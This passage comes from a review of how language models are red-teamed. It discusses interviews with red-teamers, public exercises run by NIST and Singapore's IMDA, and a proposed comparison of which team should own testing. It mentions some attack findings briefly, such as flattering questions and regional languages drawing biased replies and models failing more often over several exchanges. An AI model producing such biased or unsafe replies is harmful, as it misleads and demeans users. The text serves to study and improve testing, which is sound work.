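People who reuse a dataset still have to decide which harms matter. One person chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from a well-known collection because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. A third struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. The people making these decisions were mostly doctoral students in computing.

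None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. OpenAI, by contrast, brought in clinicians. One interviewee said a machine could not reliably tell whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate, so a professional was needed to judge them. Another pointed out that a model may answer a question about bombs with fictional instructions that would not work, and the tester must then decide whether answering at all was a failure.

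Nineteen of the 22 tested single messages, and only three tested longer conversations. Testing single messages also implies a definition of harm, because it treats failure as something that happens in one reply. Feffer and colleagues likewise had their judge score each reply separately. The interview study cites an experiment in which some models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five exchanges in English. Single-message tests would also miss most of the problem in the ChatGPT cases.

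These interviews provide little evidence about how companies test their products. Of the 22 people interviewed, 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, although the researchers had invited 16 industry practitioners. Academic researchers often have no product in mind, so it is unsurprising that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that they neglected users and context. One interviewee who did consider context first asked what the application was for, such as answering an insurance company's customers, and only then chose the data.

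The interviews show how a definition can spread from one research project to the next without anyone choosing it again. We can fairly safely infer that some of these definitions also reach commercial products, since developers can download the same datasets and filters. As a quick check before using a borrowed dataset, a product team can read 100 of its prompts and count how many describe something that could go wrong in its own product.

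### Public exercises that defined harm for each product

Another way to avoid inherited definitions of harm is to write new ones for each product or country and let the public do the testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises from late 2024, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised with government partners. Several of the paper's authors worked at Humane Intelligence, so the paper's favourable verdict on public red-teaming comes partly from the organisers.

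Any adult living in the United States could sign up for an online exercise run with the US standards institute NIST, and 457 people enrolled. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that the exercise was part of a larger pilot, and that five organisations submitted seven applications to that pilot. Each application had one or more of three functions: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals, or planning trips.

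NIST (2025) gave each job its own definition of failure. The television guide failed if it revealed a plot twist or withheld harmless information about the series. The meal planner failed if it ignored a user's allergy, and the travel planner failed if it confidently described a route that did not exist, such as driving from San Diego to Honolulu. These faults stood in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that a model should not reveal.

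Even with clear rules, annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken its rule. In 741 judgments, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (15 per cent). Deciding whether a sentence spoils a television series should be easier than deciding whether a reply harms a grieving person, so other testers should probably expect at least as much doubt.

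The pilot also tested applications in three ways: with a fixed list of prompts, with red-teamers, and with people who simply tried to use them. NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers | People using it normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
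| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each way of testing gave the worst score for one application. The television guide scored worse with people who wanted to use it than with people who were trying to break it. This supports the practitioners who complained that red-teaming neglects normal users. It also suggests a simple way to include them, by giving people an ordinary task and then asking how it went.

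The scores are too rough to support much more than that. The fixed list had only three prompts for the television guide, five for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner. The scores for red-teamers and normal users also include the testers' own opinions, which the fixed-list scores lack. NIST warns against comparing one application's scores with another's.

The 30 highest-scoring participants in the online round then tested office software from four companies at a security conference in October 2024. They worked through six categories of risk from a NIST framework and were asked to judge whether the framework was useful for testing. Kennedy and colleagues describe how the event worked but do not report how many faults the testers found or what they thought of the framework.

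The third exercise, in Singapore, involved the most effort to define harm. Experts from nine Asian countries met in online workshops before the testing and chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. The Indian experts added caste to the organisers' list, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. A standard list of biases from the United States might well have left out both.

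The testers were told to behave like ordinary users with no wish to cause trouble. IMDA, the Singapore government agency that ran the exercise, reports in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) that 54 experts working in person submitted 2,209 replies from four models as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Another 308 people took part online and submitted 3,104 replies, of which annotators accepted 1,887. Flattering questions worked especially well. Models that might have refused to say which Korean province had the ugliest people did say which had the prettiest.

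In both rounds, annotators rejected about four submissions in ten. The report does not break down the reasons, but some rejections probably reflect disagreement about what counts as bias, even after workshops and written guidance. The report also counts accepted cases without giving the total number of attempts, so the counts show that the models produced biased replies but not how often an ordinary user would see one.

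Two of the report's other figures partly reflect how the organisers set up the exercise. Testers got 86.1 per cent of their accepted results with a single message, but the scoring system encouraged single messages because the organisers wanted to turn them into an automated test later. Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of accepted results, which may mean safeguards are weaker outside English, or that people find it easier to provoke a model in the language they speak best. IMDA mentions the second possibility and treats its findings as indications only.

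IMDA ran the challenge again in 2026, this time testing for security harm in applications instead of content harm in models. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries testing whether AI applications leaked data. Because the harm and the systems under test changed together, comparing the two challenges cannot show how either change affected the results.

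### The same product under different owners

None of these studies gives the same product to different teams and compares the results, so none tests whether it matters which team is responsible for red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues changed the wording of one automated attacker's instructions. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed individuals about their own work. The people in the public exercises did not work for the companies whose models they tested, and they had no part in fixing the models or deciding on their release.

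A company could run such a study by giving the same version of an email agent to its security team, its responsible-AI team and a mixed team, with equal time and the same tools. Each team would write its own definition of harm before it started. Outside judges would then rate the severity of all the findings without knowing which team had made them. The company would have to repeat the comparison on a range of products, because one agent's faults might happen to suit one of the teams.

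This would show who finds what, but ownership also covers repairs and release. To study those, a company would have to randomly assign products to different teams and record which faults they fixed, how long the repairs took and whether anyone delayed a launch. Microsoft reviews enough products each year to try this on the less risky ones. It would also have to publish the results, including any that showed its current arrangement is wrong.
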